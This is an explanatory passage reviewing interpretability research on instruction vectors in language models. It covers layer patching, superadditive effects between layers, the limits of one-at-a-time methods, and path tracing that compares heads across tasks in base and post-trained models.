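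In the table, the logit rises after each stage of post-training on all four tasks, which resembles the two jumps in Davidson and colleagues' function vectors, but the rank hardly changes. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on rank, because a patch can raise the logits of all tokens without favouring the right one. In the 1B models, the base version's best rank gains are at least as large as those of the post-trained versions. On flying, its best gain is 0.17, against 0.05 after fine-tuning and 0.04 after preference optimization.

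They also wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction with the help of a language model and trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the recorded state. The classifier was more than 98% accurate for every task, in both base and post-trained models, so the tasks are evidently distinguishable without post-training. This is an easy test, though, because most ways to ask for an antonym probably contain "antonym" or "opposite", and a classifier may need only a trace of those words.

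### When two layers do more than their sum

The states are easy to separate with a linear classifier, but their effects don't simply add up. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that patching two layers together often helps more than the two separate effects combined:

$$f(\{i, j\}) \;\geq\; f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\})$$

Here $f$ is the improvement from patching the layers in the brackets. They call this superadditivity. The clearest case is the flying task in the 1B base model, where patching layers 4 and 8 together raises the reciprocal rank by 0.17. Neither layer alone is among the ten best choices, the weakest of which raises it by 0.05, so their separate effects add up to about 0.10 at most. Patching layers 5, 8 and 10 together raises it by 0.22.

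On the adjective tasks, a single layer often produces the full gain. After fine-tuning, for example, layer 3 alone gives the 1B model a gain of 0.14 on antonyms, and no pair of layers gives a larger one.

Reciprocal rank can also produce superadditivity by itself. Suppose the correct answer starts in 100th place, and either patch alone moves it to 10th, a gain of 0.09. If both together move it to first place, the gain is 0.99, although the two patches may have added equal amounts to the answer's score. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern for logits, which this objection doesn't affect. Their significance tests are weaker evidence, because the inequality counts ties as successes and the published t-values match a test that compares a share between 0 and 1 with 50 instead of 0.5. That mistake would give an enormous t-value for any share.

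The way patching works could plausibly produce a real effect. In the patched run, no instruction precedes the filler token, so after the patch at layer 4, the next layers can't collect more information from the instruction's words. In a normal run they would, and a second patch at layer 8 supplies what they would have collected by then. If the query's tokens need one piece of information early and another later, either patch alone could be nearly useless.

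### What this means for methods that add vectors

Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if a researcher restores the first or second component and 0 otherwise, and suppose the improvement is

$$f(a, b) = 0.03\,a + 0.03\,b + 0.11\,ab$$

Restoring both gives 0.17, but testing each separately gives only 0.03 and misses the interaction, which is the largest term. The causal indirect effect has the same limitation because it tests one head at a time. If following an instruction depends more on combinations of heads than learning from demonstrations does, ranking heads by this effect will make instruction heads look weak and diffuse, as they do in Davidson and colleagues' results. This remains a possibility because nobody has compared the size of the interactions under the two kinds of prompt.

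A function vector has a related limit. Researchers insert it at a single layer, so it can't supply one piece of information at layer 4 and another at layer 8. Inserting a separate vector at each of several layers would remove this limit, and comparing their combined effect with each vector's effect on its own would measure the interaction directly.

Adding vectors can still be useful. A single addition of Davidson and colleagues' instruction vectors raises accuracy a great deal. Those vectors come from the last token of the prompt, where the network may already have combined the pieces. The nonlinearity gives more reason to distrust a negative result, because a vector may have a weak effect only because the method separated parts that work together.

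### Different routes for different tasks

Since one-at-a-time patching can mislead, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced how information flows through the network without intervening. They replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the prompt in question. For example, a common type of unit passes positive inputs on and blocks negative ones. For a fixed input $x$, a block of such units is just a product of matrices:

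$$W_2\, D\, W_1\, x$$

where $D$ has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that passes its input and a 0 for each that blocks it. The whole network then becomes a sum of paths from input tokens to the output. There are far too many to list, so they followed only the token or tokens to which each head attends most, and kept the paths that put the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. Memory limits restricted this analysis to the 1B models.

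More of these paths usually started at the end of the instruction than at the other tokens examined. The exception was the flying task, whose instruction is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most of its paths started at the first full stop, where the description of the task is already complete.

They then compared which heads lie on the paths for antonyms and for comparatives. The measure is the number of heads active in both tasks divided by the number active in either, so 1 means identical sets:

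| Tokens followed per head | Layers | Base | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–2 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 6–9 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 10–15 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0–2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6–9 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10–15 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Both tasks use nearly the same heads in the first layers, but the heads differ more in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the instruction vector acts as a "circuit selector" that determines the path of later processing. They think a base model can build the vector, but that the vector can't select circuits without instruction tuning.

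The first part of the claim has better support than the second. In layers 6 to 9, the two tasks separate more after post-training. In the last layers, the result depends on how many tokens the tracing follows, and with two tokens the base model separates the tasks most. The method also takes each head's attention as given, so it shows which heads lie on a route but not that the instruction vector caused them to be on it. The 1B base model gains at least as much in rank from its own patched instruction states as the post-trained models do from theirs, so its later layers must be able to use those states in some way.

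Base models already form a distinguishable state at the end of the instruction, and several of them respond well to a finished instruction vector at the last token. So post-training may mainly improve how the model carries the task from the instruction to the place where it produces the answer.

Laubrock found this kind of pattern when he asked models whether negated statements were true. Linear classifiers could almost perfectly read whether a statement was true from every model's internal states, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this, and post-training corrected those answers. He then copied internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers onward, the correction came from the states at positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the states at the statement itself also contributed.

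The same exchange would work for instructions. Llama-2 7B is a good candidate because post-training raises its accuracy with instructions by 19 points. Copying the post-trained model's states into the base model separately at the instruction's words, the query and the last token would show where that gain arises.
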